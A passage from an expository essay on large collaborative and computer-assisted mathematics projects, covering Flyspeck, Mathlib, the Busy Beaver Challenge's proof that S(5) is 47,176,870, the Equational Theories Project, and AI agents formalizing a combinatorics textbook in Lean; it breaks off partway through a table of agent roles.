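Scholze and Clausen had found the proof, but even Scholze had trouble keeping all of it in mind at once. In a progress report in June 2021, he wrote that Commelin had been able to formalize the core while seeing only one or two steps ahead, because Lean kept track of the rest. Commelin could thus check the argument without first understanding it as a whole. The physicist and blogger Peter Woit admits in *Various Math Items* that he had suspected a clever plot to trick people into checking the proof by hand while preparing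 for a computer check, which he had thought very unlikely to succeed.

The proof was correct apart from small slips, but Scholze had not understood why he needed to leave the real numbers for a more complicated number system partway through. The volunteers had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry for one of the lemmas, and this made him see that the change of number system replaced a non-convex problem about real numbers with a convex one about integers. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace one of the proof's most advanced ingredients.

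So this group replaced the referees for a proof that Scholze doubted they would check thoroughly enough. It also improved the proof in places, which the Freiman-Ruzsa volunteers had little occasion to do. The theorem and the proof strategy still came from two people.

### Flyspeck

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and were 99 percent certain it was right, but they could not check everything. Hales turned to formalization because they had given up.

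Hales launched the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof, and expected it to take twenty years. Tao (2024) reports in *Machine assisted proof* that Hales and 21 other contributors finished in eleven. Lean did not exist when they started, and they used two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. They had to verify the calculations as well as the reasoning.

Hales depended on the others for the labour, but he shaped the project more than Tao or Commelin shaped theirs. He co-wrote the original proof and led the formalization. He also reworked the argument into a form better suited to a computer and published it in 2012 as *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*. It is hard to imagine Flyspeck without him, whereas someone else could probably have coded most of the Freiman-Ruzsa lemmas.

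None of the three projects had to find a proof. Rute (December 2024) asked in *Using ITPs for large scale collaborations* how far people had used proof assistants for large collaborations on new mathematics. The only reply named only the Equational Theories Project and omitted the Busy Beaver Challenge, which had finished a few months earlier.

### Mathlib and the limits of volunteer labour

The three-week result also depended on years of earlier volunteer work, since most of the definitions the Freiman-Ruzsa group needed were already in Mathlib. The group has been moving its own general results there. Mathlib is therefore the largest collaboration discussed here, and a better test than any single theorem of whether progress continues to increase as more people join.

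*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, March 2026) puts the library at roughly 2.2 million lines of code. The library covers much of an undergraduate degree and selected graduate topics. After accelerating rapidly, its growth has become roughly linear in recent years. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that it would have to grow by several orders of magnitude to cover a substantial fraction of the mathematical literature. At a constant rate, even a tenfold increase would take many decades.

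Degenne said in 2023 that more and more people were contributing to Mathlib, though still only a few in each area of mathematics. If the number of contributors has kept rising while the library has grown linearly, each additional person has been adding less. One likely reason is that every contribution has to fit with the existing library. The slides *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* describe one improvement that required much discussion beforehand and edits to 117 files. The library then had 25 maintainers, and according to the slides, large revisions would become increasingly difficult. The maintainers must also judge whether a definition is general enough and whether a lemma duplicates an existing one.

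Lines of code are an imperfect measure, because a good revision may shorten the library and many finished projects keep most of their work in separate repositories. Even so, formalization was slow. Tao estimated in 2024 that writing a correct formal proof was about twenty times as hard as writing an ordinary one. AI has since made it faster. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports that by June 2026 AI systems took only hours to finish almost every task Tao posted in a number theory project, where expert volunteers had recently needed weeks.

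## The fifth Busy Beaver number: a result by an online community

In 2022, the computer science graduate student Tristan Stérin founded an online community called the Busy Beaver Challenge. Unlike the formalization projects, which began with a written proof, it began with only a conjecture that the fifth Busy Beaver number is 47,176,870. In 2024, its members proved the conjecture in Coq, the proof assistant since renamed Rocq. Most of them were amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

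### A machine that halts after six steps

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, labelled A, B and so on. At each step, its state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes there, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next.

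In the Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, every machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. Some machines halt and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states takes before halting.

For two states the answer is six, and this machine achieves it:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
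|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

It visits only four cells, starting on the third:

| Step | State | Reads | The four cells afterwards | Head moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 0 1 0 | Right |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 0 1 1 | Left |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 0 1 1 | Left |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 1 1 1 | Left |
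| 5 | A | 0 | 1 1 1 1 | Right |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 1 1 1 | Right, and halts |

If we change the first instruction to "write 0, move right, stay in A", the head drifts to the right forever.

The first four Busy Beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can calculate S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could tell whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for S(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will halt. Each new value therefore needs its own proof.

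### Deciding 181 million machines

Proving that S(5) is 47,176,870 requires showing that every five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. The instruction table of such a machine has ten entries. Each is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or one of 20 possible instructions, so there are 21¹⁰ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Many of these differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. In the 1960s, Allen Brady, who later proved the value of S(4), found a way to avoid such duplicates. His method starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the running machine needs it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

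About 48 million of them halt, and a modern computer can easily run each one to the end. The other 133 million run forever, which is harder to prove because no amount of running a machine shows that it will never stop. Proving that a machine runs forever can be as hard as any problem in number theory. For example, one 25-state machine halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Until the project finished, nobody knew whether some five-state machine encoded a problem of this kind.

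The participants wrote deciders, programs that examine a machine and classify it as halting, never halting or undecided. Turing's theorem rules out a decider that settles every machine, but one that recognizes a single kind of behaviour can settle millions. The most productive decider looks for loops. If a machine returns to the same state, head position and tape, it must repeat forever. It also runs forever if it keeps repeating a pattern of moves, each time further along the tape.

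Most of the other deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. Suppose, for example, that whenever a machine reads a 0 it writes a 1 and moves right, and that it halts only on reading a 1. One such set contains every situation in which the head's cell and all the cells to its right hold 0. The blank starting tape is in the set, and each step leads to another situation in the set. The machine never reads a 1 in any of them, so it never halts. The set can include many situations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it simpler to describe.

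Deciders turned the conjecture into a divisible problem. Someone could write one without understanding anybody else's, run it on the machines still undecided, and post the results. Participants shared more than twenty collections of deciders, in languages from C++ to Haskell. The final proof used the following methods, in roughly this order:

| Method | Machines settled | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
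| Finding loops | 175,373,810 | mxdys |
| Fences built from short strings of symbols | 6,005,142 | Fenner, Georgiev, savask, mxdys |
| Fences built from repeated blocks | 6,577 | mxdys |
| Fences built from finite automata | 23 | Blanchard, Naściszewski, Deka |
| The same, with numerical weights | 17 | Iijil |
| Running the machine to the end, or reducing it to a settled one | 207 | No separate credit |
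| Individual proofs | 13 | Nine people |

These counts are a poor guide to who contributed most, because each method handled only the machines that earlier ones had left. The loop decider settled 97 percent of all the machines, but Shen Lin had already described a way to detect such loops in a 1963 thesis. A few machines near the bottom of the table took far more thought.

### What one or two people had already done

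Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine in 1989, with a computer search that took about ten days. The previous record, from a contest in Dortmund, was 134,467 steps. Two people had the right answer 35 years before the online community proved it. But a search like theirs only finds machines that halt, and they could not rule out that a machine still running would eventually halt after more steps than the winner.

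Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer also known as Skelet, came close to a proof on his own. In 2003 he published a program that he claimed settled every five-state machine except 43. His work was very good. The 13 machines that eventually needed individual proofs were all among his 43 or among others he had marked as easy to settle by hand, and the second method in the table is a simplified and improved version of one of his. But his program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, which made his claim very hard to check. Five years later Joachim Hertel claimed to have left only 100 machines undecided, after settling 900 by hand. As far as Blanchard and colleagues know, he never released those proofs or his code.

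The community passed the first of the three tests because it solved a problem that strong individuals had not, though only a few people had seriously tried. Quanta Magazine reports that Busy Beaver researchers mostly worked alone before 2022 and treated the search as a competition.

Stérin's website gave contributors a shared list of undecided machines. The list began with 88,664,064 machines, and visitors could see how many remained, much as Polymath8 participants could watch the bound on prime gaps fall. The group accepted a decider only after a second person had independently rewritten it and got the same results, and someone had written a proof that it was correct. This addressed the main weakness of Georgiev's and Hertel's work, which was that others could not easily check it.

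### Who took part

When the paper appeared, the community's chat server had about 1,300 members, about 400 of whom had written messages. The paper has nineteen authors, chosen because their contributions were key to the result. Fourteen list no university or research institute. Two of the other five, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, are Coq experts who joined to review the finished proof. Most contributors are students or work in software, several use pseudonyms, and most have never met in person.

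This group was very different from the one behind the first Polymath project, whose core consisted of people Gowers already knew. Amateurs could join more easily because writing a decider takes programming skill and ingenuity more than years of training in a branch of mathematics. But the participants exchanged about 135,000 messages at all hours, and many newcomers found this overwhelming. A few members kept track of what the group knew, as the maintainers of an open-source program do.

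Most discoveries came from one person or a few people at a time, who then posted them for everyone else. Blanchard and colleagues compare this arrangement to a hub with spokes. Little of the work resembled that of the "super-mathematician" Gowers had imagined, but several people did work in turn on the solutions to the hardest machines.

### The last thirteen machines

By 2023, the community had narrowed the problem to about 30 machines (Xu, 2024, *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*). In the final proof, 13 machines still needed arguments of their own. Ten of these belong to two families of five similar machines each, and the other three are unique.

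Skelet #1, named after Georgiev's list, eventually settles into a loop, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each repetition then takes more than eight billion steps. No computer could reach the loop by running the machine one step at a time. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop by working out rules that let them skip huge numbers of steps, and Ligocki analysed the machine's behaviour in detail. Maja Kądziołka then confirmed the result in Coq.

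Skelet #10 keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape. They represent each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the previous two), never using two neighbours in the sequence. For example, 17 is 13 + 3 + 1, which is written as 100101. The machine halts if the counters get out of sync. Ligocki and Dan Briggs each proved that they never do, and Kądziołka formalized Ligocki's proof.

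The last machine to be settled was Skelet #17, which maintains a growing list of whole numbers and transforms it by complicated rules. It halts if the first two numbers are ever both zero while all the rest are even. The pseudonymous contributor savask worked out this description, and Chris Xu used it in a separate paper to prove that the machine never halts. Another contributor, known only as mxdys, wrote a different proof in almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

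### The proof by mxdys

The group had not planned a formal proof. Nathan Fenner had verified some deciders with a program-checking tool in 2022, and Kądziołka and Jason Yuen later wrote Coq proofs for 12 of the 13 difficult machines. But participants agreed that generating the full list of machines inside a proof assistant would be too laborious to verify and too slow to run. They expected to rely on the website's database and trust that it was complete.

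In the spring of 2024 mxdys surprised the community with a Coq program for the whole proof. It generates every machine, applies deciders that Coq has verified, and checks that none is left undecided. The first version left 82 machines undecided, the second left only Skelet #17, and the third left none. The community announced the result on 2 July. To check the theorem, a reader need only trust Coq and read a 121-line file that states what the theorem means, so it did not matter that mxdys was anonymous. This automatic checking is also why Bolan and colleagues found their own project closer to this one than to Polymath.

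The proof was both a crowd result and one person's achievement. The Busy Beaver Challenge's official announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, states that mxdys used or improved the work of more than ten other contributors. Others had invented several of the deciders and solved all the difficult machines except Skelet #17, for which Xu had found an independent proof. But mxdys assembled the proof alone, wrote new deciders, and carried out the step that the rest of the group thought impractical.

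Without mxdys, the others would probably still have proved the result, because they had so few machines left. Their proof would have been longer and harder to trust. Blanchard and colleagues write that even an informal proof would have been much more complex without mxdys's innovations. It is less clear that mxdys could have proved the result without two years of other people's work.

It is hard to tell from the record whether more contributors brought more progress. Much of the benefit of a large, open group may have come from the chance that someone like mxdys would join. Quanta Magazine calls mxdys a newcomer, and a small closed team could hardly have recruited an unknown person with no public credentials. Bostrom's MegaEarth would also benefit from having more exceptional people. But mxdys combined methods invented by several people, so the result did not depend on one exceptional person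 alone.

The formal proof has since become much easier to reproduce. In July 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the community's monthly newsletter, reported that Marcelo Fornet had translated the proof into Lean with help from the AI system Claude. The proofs for Skelet #17 and Skelet #1 were again the last to be finished.

### The sixth number

Brady's method removes duplicate six-state machines and leaves about 33 billion to decide. Deciders and individual proofs have settled nearly all of them. The list of undecided machines that mxdys maintains had 1,416 entries in November 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025). By 30 October 2026 it had 608, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*.

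AI systems account for a growing part of this progress. In August 2026, mxdys used a language model to write proofs for 20 machines and reported that the model had also produced 32 other Rocq proofs. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) noted that 18 of the 20 were still under review. The list shrank by 167 machines between 8 and 30 September, and BusyBeaverWiki names the increasing use of AI solvers as a large factor.

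Two obstacles that did not arise with five states may still prevent a complete answer. One is that some six-state machines run for an extremely long time before halting. In June 2025 mxdys found one that runs for more steps than an exponential tower of 2s whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. Contributors can study such a machine only by proving shortcuts that let them skip many steps at once, and one of the undecided machines may run even longer before it halts.

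The other obstacle is a group of machines that the community calls Cryptids. Whether they halt depends on number theory problems that appear to be very hard. The best-known Cryptid is Antihydra, which mxdys discovered in 2024. It in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly turns an even number *x* into 3*x*/2 and an odd one into (3*x* − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

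If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, Antihydra becomes less and less likely to halt as the sequence goes on. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it ever halts at about one in 10 to the power 224 million, but nobody has proved that it never does. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 under a similar rule (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add 1).

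More deciders and more contributors could still shorten the list, because most of the machines on it can be worked on separately. Nobody knows how to divide the work on Antihydra, and S(6) will remain unknown until somebody settles it and the other Cryptids. Blanchard and colleagues predict, with some irony, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), since Brady wrote the same about S(5) in 1990.

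## The Equational Theories Project: 22 million questions shared out

On 25 September 2024, less than three months after the Busy Beaver announcement, Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to test new ways of combining many people with many kinds of software. He chose a problem in universal algebra that suited a crowd because it consisted of 22,028,942 separate yes-or-no questions. More than fifty people took part, and by 14 April 2025 they had answered every question and had the necessary proofs in Lean.

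### Magmas, laws and implications

A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members in a given order to produce a member of the same set. The operation need not follow any other rule. The integers form a magma under addition and a different one under subtraction.

An equational law is an equation that must hold for every choice of members substituted for its letters. The commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because we can substitute x for y.

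A single magma is enough to refute an implication. Suppose x ◇ y is the average of the numbers x and y. Order makes no difference, so the commutative law holds. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is the average of 0 and 2, which is 1. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law.

The project covered the 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times, and numbered them. The commutative law is E43 and the associative law is E4512. Each law might imply any of the other 4,693, which gives 22,028,942 questions. Earlier researchers had worked out such relations for dozens of laws, or made a start on about a hundred, but Bolan and colleagues know of no previous attempt with thousands. No program can decide every question of this kind, just as none can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, so Tao could not know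 in advance that the project would finish.

### From 22 million questions to 600,000 proofs

About 37 percent of the implications are true. Lean would have taken far too long to check 22 million separate theorems, but most of the answers follow from others.

The first saving comes from transitivity. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. In a chain of ten laws, each implying the next, nine proofs establish 45 implications. One refutation can also give others. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B cannot imply C, because A would then imply C through B.

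The second shortcut, duality, is to read every product backwards. Since x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, its mirror image x = y ◇ x must also imply x = x ◇ x.

The 4,694 laws also turned out to fall into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws. The largest group contains 1,496 laws that hold only in a magma with a single member. One of them is x = y ◇ z, whose right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so all possible values of x must be equal.

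The project settled all 8.2 million true implications with 10,657 direct proofs, and the 13.9 million false ones with 586,925 refutations. Many of these refutations came from the same magmas. For example, a magma that satisfies 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications.

Lean checked these proofs and refutations, but ordinary programs derived the remaining answers from them. The day after the project reached its goal, Mario Carneiro, one of the contributors, reported in the group's chat that he had "proved false" (derived a contradiction) with a script that explains how each answer follows from the Lean theorems. The script seemed to have combined a result about finite magmas with results about all magmas. The proofs were sound, but Lean did not check the part of the system that contained the mistake.

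### Tables, formulas, greedy constructions and theorem provers

The simplest way to find a counterexample was to try small magmas. A magma with four members is a 4 × 4 multiplication table with four choices for each entry, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, of them. Contributors tested every magma with up to four members in 165 hours of processor time. A selection of 524 magmas refuted 13,632,566 implications, about 98 percent of the false ones. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ magmas with five members, too many to try, and random ones satisfied too few laws to be useful.

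Contributors could reach larger magmas by using a formula in place of a table. In a linear model, x ◇ y is *a*x + *b*y for fixed *a* and *b*, which are both one half in the averaging example. A linear model can show, for instance, that law E1286, x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply x = x ◇ x. The model uses the numbers from 0 to 10, and x ◇ y is the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. If we multiply out the right-hand side of E1286 from the innermost bracket, we get x + 7y, then 8x + 7y, then 8x + 14y, which leaves the same remainder as 8x + 3y, and finally 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x. E1286 therefore holds, but x = x ◇ x fails because 1 ◇ 1 is 8. The search of small tables could not have found a counterexample, because apart from the one-member magma, no magma with fewer than seven members satisfies E1286.

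Some counterexamples have to be infinite. Contributors built many of these with greedy constructions, which fill in an infinite table one entry at a time. They used one to show that E73, x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), does not imply E4380, x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. We start with three entries that break E4380: 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2 and 1 ◇ 0 = 3. When x = 0, the left side of E4380 is 2 and the right side is 3. Law E73 also requires 0 ◇ 2 = 0. Whenever we then need a missing product *a* ◇ *b*, we set it equal to a new element *c* and add any entry that E73 now requires.

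A collision occurs when the law requires one entry to have two values. If x ◇ y and z ◇ y both equalled w, E73 would require y ◇ (y ◇ w) to be both x and z. To prevent this, we add a rule that different members multiplied by y on the right must give different answers, and check that we can always follow it. Contributors found suitable rules by trial and error, partly by computer, but some rules needed inspiration. People checking these arguments by hand often overlooked special cases. Automated theorem provers and Lean exposed gaps that sometimes required major changes to the rules.

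Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical methods without a language model, proved nearly all the true implications. To show that one law implies another, they assume the first law, assume that the second fails for some members, and combine these statements until they reach a contradiction. One such proof shows that x = y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x)) implies x = y ◇ (z ◇ (y ◇ x)). Under the first law, every member is a product of two members, so z ◇ w can be any member, and we can replace it with a single letter.

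The group mostly used the provers Vampire and Prover9, along with Mace4, which searches for finite counterexamples. Because such programs can contain bugs, contributors wrote scripts that rebuilt each proof step by step in Lean. Contributors also misplaced quantifiers (the "for all" and "there exists" of logic) when giving problems to the provers, which led to false proofs for the one finite question the project never settled.

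### Three weeks for nearly everything, six months for the rest

By 16 October, three weeks after the launch, 362 questions were still open, less than 0.002 percent of the total. The last of them took another six months to resolve.

The participants called the remaining questions "immune" to the standard methods. For some of these, they could prove that no linear model, or no finite table, would provide a counterexample. About two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction, so a method that worked for one was of limited use for the others.

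The hardest question was whether E1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), implies E817, x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). The implication fails, but only in infinite magmas. Under E1729, if we multiply x by y on the left, then by y on the right, then by y ◇ y on the left, we get x back. In a finite magma, each step must then be reversible, so we can move the last step to the front and still get x. This gives (y ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ x)) ◇ y = x. If x is y ◇ y, the equation becomes (y ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ (y ◇ y))) ◇ y = y ◇ y. Cancelling the final y on each side gives E817.

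This argument fails for infinite sets. On the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, adding 1 and then subtracting 1 always returns the original number, but subtracting 1 first is impossible for 0. The billions of small tables and the linear models based on remainders were therefore useless for this question.

The participants eventually built a counterexample "squares first", because E1729 gives a special role to the squares y ◇ y. They chose a simple magma to serve as the set of squares and added new members outside it. They then defined the square of each new member, the products of squares with new members, and finally the products of new members with one another. Several of these stages needed a greedy construction. The participants revised the written argument and the Lean code together several times over many months, and the finished proof, written by several people, is just over 4,000 lines long.

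Other hard cases required going back and forth between paper and Lean. Petracci, who wrote a master's thesis on the project, describes how formalization exposed errors in the informal proof that E1516 does not imply E255.

### Sharing out the work

In the Freiman-Ruzsa project, Tao kept the list of tasks and recorded by hand who was doing what. In the Equational Theories Project, software did most of this. A contributor usually raised an idea on Zulip, and an organizer turned it into a task on GitHub, which also held the code. Anyone could claim a task by commenting on it, but only one person could hold it at a time, and contributors who got stuck could give it up. When a contributor submitted work, a server compiled the whole project and checked the proofs. A maintainer then reviewed the submission and merged it. The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same system.

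People could also pick their own problems. An online dashboard showed how many questions remained, and a tool called Equation Explorer listed what each law was known to imply. Another tool, Finite Magma Explorer, tested any multiplication table a visitor typed in and, if the table settled an open question, showed instructions for contributing it. A participant could therefore make progress with one small table or one new proof method, without understanding anyone else's work.

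This left plenty of work for the maintainers. They welcomed newcomers, reviewed definitions, helped people who were stuck and repaired the automation, at all hours because contributors lived in many time zones. Ten days after the launch, Shreyas Srinivas, who worked on the project's organization, remarked that "even simple problems become extremely challenging at scale". Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers' role to that of a principal investigator and senior postdocs on a large experiment, and regret having started with too few maintainers, because some poor early decisions became hard to undo. For example, contributors built their own theory of free magmas before noticing that Mathlib already had one.

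### Who did what

In the same discussion, Tao leaned towards publishing under the project's name, as the Polymath projects had done with their pseudonym. The final report instead has 34 named authors, and a companion document describes each person's part under standard headings. This partly addresses the worry about credit that junior participants had raised in Polymath8. Seven authors give no affiliation, and a few others work for companies. Pace Nielsen, who had taken part in Polymath8, is also an author.

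Tao was the main organizer. He chose the problem, set the goal and kept a daily log during the busiest period. He also worked on the mathematics and recorded videos in which he formalized individual implications. But other people led much of the technical work. Pietro Monticone supplied the template that combined the website, the blueprint and the automatic checks. Carneiro had written one of the independent programs that rechecked the proofs.

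Vlad Tsyrklevich separately studied which implications hold for finite magmas. In the thread *Austin pairs* (Tsyrklevich and Weber, 2024), he reported on 22 October that he could settle about 75 of the 718 finite questions still open, using a simple brute-force method that generalized two known results. When the group discussed automating greedy constructions in November, Tao named another contributor, Daniel Weber, as the person to "properly weigh in". In Polymath8, the other participants had mostly relied on Tao for such judgements.

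The project could probably have answered the easy questions even if any one of these people had been missing. It is less clear that it could have attracted fifty volunteers without Tao, given what Massot had written about how famous mathematicians draw people in.

### Language models in 2024

Some participants initially hoped that language models would write many of the proofs. The public models of late 2024 were much less useful for this than automated theorem provers, and the group mostly stopped using language models for mathematics. The models helped write code for the websites and completed lines of Lean for people formalizing a known argument.

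The models made one notable mathematical contribution. For the law E3523, x ◇ y = x ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ z), ChatGPT guessed a complete rewriting system, a set of rules that reduces every expression to a standard form. Two expressions are equal under the law exactly when their standard forms match, so once contributors had verified the guess, it settled every question about what E3523 implies. On most of the hard refutations, the models suggested nothing that people had not already thought of.

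A much smaller neural network predicted answers surprisingly well. Contributors trained it on 60 percent of the pairs of laws, and it was right on 99.7 percent of the pairs held back for testing. Trained on only 0.1 percent of the pairs, about 22,000, it was still right 92 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for always answering "no". But an error rate of 0.3 percent means about 66,000 wrong answers across the whole list, far more than the 362 questions that were open when the contributors trained it, so its predictions could only help contributors decide where to look for a proof.

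### Why it worked

Bolan and colleagues give eight reasons for the project's success, and five concern the problem more than the people. The goal was precise, and everyone could see how much remained. The work split into independent parts. Newcomers needed to know little algebra or Lean. The questions ranged from trivial to very hard, so a method that failed on its intended question often settled an easier one. Existing theorem provers could handle many of the questions without much adaptation.

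These features came from choosing the problem well, so the project is weak evidence about problems that mathematicians choose for their importance. It is also weak evidence that a crowd can beat strong individuals, because no individual had seriously tried to answer all these questions. Much of the work needed computers more than people. Prover9, a program from the 2000s, can prove every true implication on the list with suitable settings, and a search of small tables refuted nearly all the false ones. A single expert with these programs could probably have settled most of the questions, though few participants had that expertise when they began.

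The other three reasons concern how people worked together. They had one place for discussion and one for code, they built their own tools for exploring the results, and they welcomed methods that nobody had planned to use. The last is the best argument for having many contributors, because no single method came close to settling everything and people kept arriving with new ones. A later contributor, for instance, introduced the group to "canonizers", functions that reduce expressions to standard forms and can refute an implication without a multiplication table.

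The participants developed an elaborate theory of E854 and later found finite tables that made it unnecessary for the original questions. If they had found the tables first, they would never have developed the theory. Bolan and colleagues suspect that they missed other interesting arguments in this way by using automated theorem provers so early.

The project produced some new mathematics. Every finite magma that participants found satisfying E1485, x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)), has *n*² or 2*n*² members for some whole number *n*, but nobody has proved that this must be so. In a side project, contributors searched 298 million longer laws for single laws that completely describe division in a group. They found 179, including three already known, but have not yet formalized this result.

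### The finite question that remained

An implication can fail in general but hold for finite magmas, as with E1729 and E817. The participants found 820 such cases and settled every finite question except one and its mirror image. They could not determine whether E677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies E255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, in every finite magma. A greedy construction gives an infinite counterexample, but the method does not seem to work for finite ones.

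Tao, McNeil and Tencer (2024), in *FINITE*, opened a discussion of this question on 5 December 2024, and it ran for more than a year. The exchange on the third day was the kind of collaboration Gowers had hoped for in 2009. Jose Brox posted a proof by Prover9 that E255 does follow if multiplication on the right is reversible. Tao asked for a version that people could understand, since it might show what a counterexample would have to look like. Matthew Bolan extracted the main idea within an hour, and Tao simplified it six minutes later.

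In a finite magma satisfying E677, we can cancel on the left, so a ◇ b = a ◇ c implies b = c. Suppose that y ◇ x = x for some y. Then E677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x is also y ◇ x, we can cancel y to get x = x ◇ (x ◇ y). Putting x in place of y in E677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). We can cancel x twice from these two expressions for x to get y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x, so y ◇ x = x is E255 for this x. A counterexample must therefore contain some x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x.

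This narrowed the search. Finite linear models cannot have such an x. Douglas McNeil tried altering known magmas a few entries at a time, which had worked for E854, and called the attempt "a complete failure". Rudi Schneider later wrote a specialized search program and built a database of finite magmas that satisfy E677. Bernhard Reinke made larger ones by gluing together copies of small ones, and in January 2026 he used this method to find the first known examples with 76 and 96 members.

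At a workshop around the end of that month, David Renshaw and George Tsoukalas, with some help from AI, built six magmas in which right cancellation fails. Any counterexample must have this property, but the property is not enough to make a magma a counterexample. The question was still open on 10 February 2026. Bolan and colleagues conjecture that a finite counterexample exists.

### What people have built on the data

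Other researchers have reused both the software and the answers. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4*, published in September 2026, covers magmas that satisfy the associative law, one of the follow-up problems Bolan and colleagues had proposed. The project's converter from Vampire to Lean supplied formal proofs of the paper's true implications, but the refutations are not yet in Lean.

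On 13 March 2026, Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis announced the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition based on the 22 million answers. The SAIR Foundation, a science and AI research organization that Tao co-founded, hosts it. In the first stage, entrants wrote a "cheat sheet" to help a small, cheap language model judge whether one law implies another. According to the SAIR Foundation's *Terence Tao Announces the 1st SAIR competition*, the leading models already answered correctly about 95 percent of the time, while weaker open models often did no better than chance.

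The cheat sheet could be at most 10 kilobytes long, and the organizers tested entries on 1,000 easy problems and 200 hard ones, as daily.dev reports. Bolan and colleagues had found that the complete table of answers compresses to about 40 kilobytes, so entrants could not copy it out. They had to find general rules that a weak model could follow and people could read. The first stage produced several reasonably accurate cheat sheets.

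The second-stage rules in SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* require entrants to support each answer with a Lean proof if the implication is true or a finite counterexample if it is false, and a program checks them. This format cannot handle a case like E1729 and E817, where every counterexample is infinite. The second stage also draws on a longer list of about 62,000 laws, including those that use the operation five times, so entrants face questions that the original project never answered.

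## Thousands of AI agents formalizing mathematics

Language models did little of the mathematics in the Equational Theories Project. In March 2026, about a year after that project reached its goal, researchers at Meta reported that AI agents had formalized an entire graduate textbook in a week. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools, in this case a code editor and Lean. The book contains full proofs, so the agents did not have to discover any. The harder problem was getting thousands of them to work on the same code without repeating or undoing each other's work.

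### One textbook and 30,000 runs

The book is Darij Grinberg's introduction to algebraic combinatorics, a text of more than 500 pages on subjects such as permutations, determinants and symmetric polynomials. Gloeckle and colleagues chose it because Mathlib had the necessary background but little of the book's content, so the agents could not simply copy existing proofs. A language model picked out the main theorems and definitions as targets. By the end of the week the agents had formalized all 340 of them, in about 130,000 lines of Lean.

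Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $100,000, or $300 per target, and think a team of human experts would have cost at least as much. They could not calculate the exact cost because their logs did not record how much of the input qualified for a discount on repeated text. Without the discount, the cost would have been $430,000.

Every agent was a fresh run of the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, with instructions for one of these roles:

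| Role | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | Write a chapter's definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with "sorry" in place of each proof | 85 |
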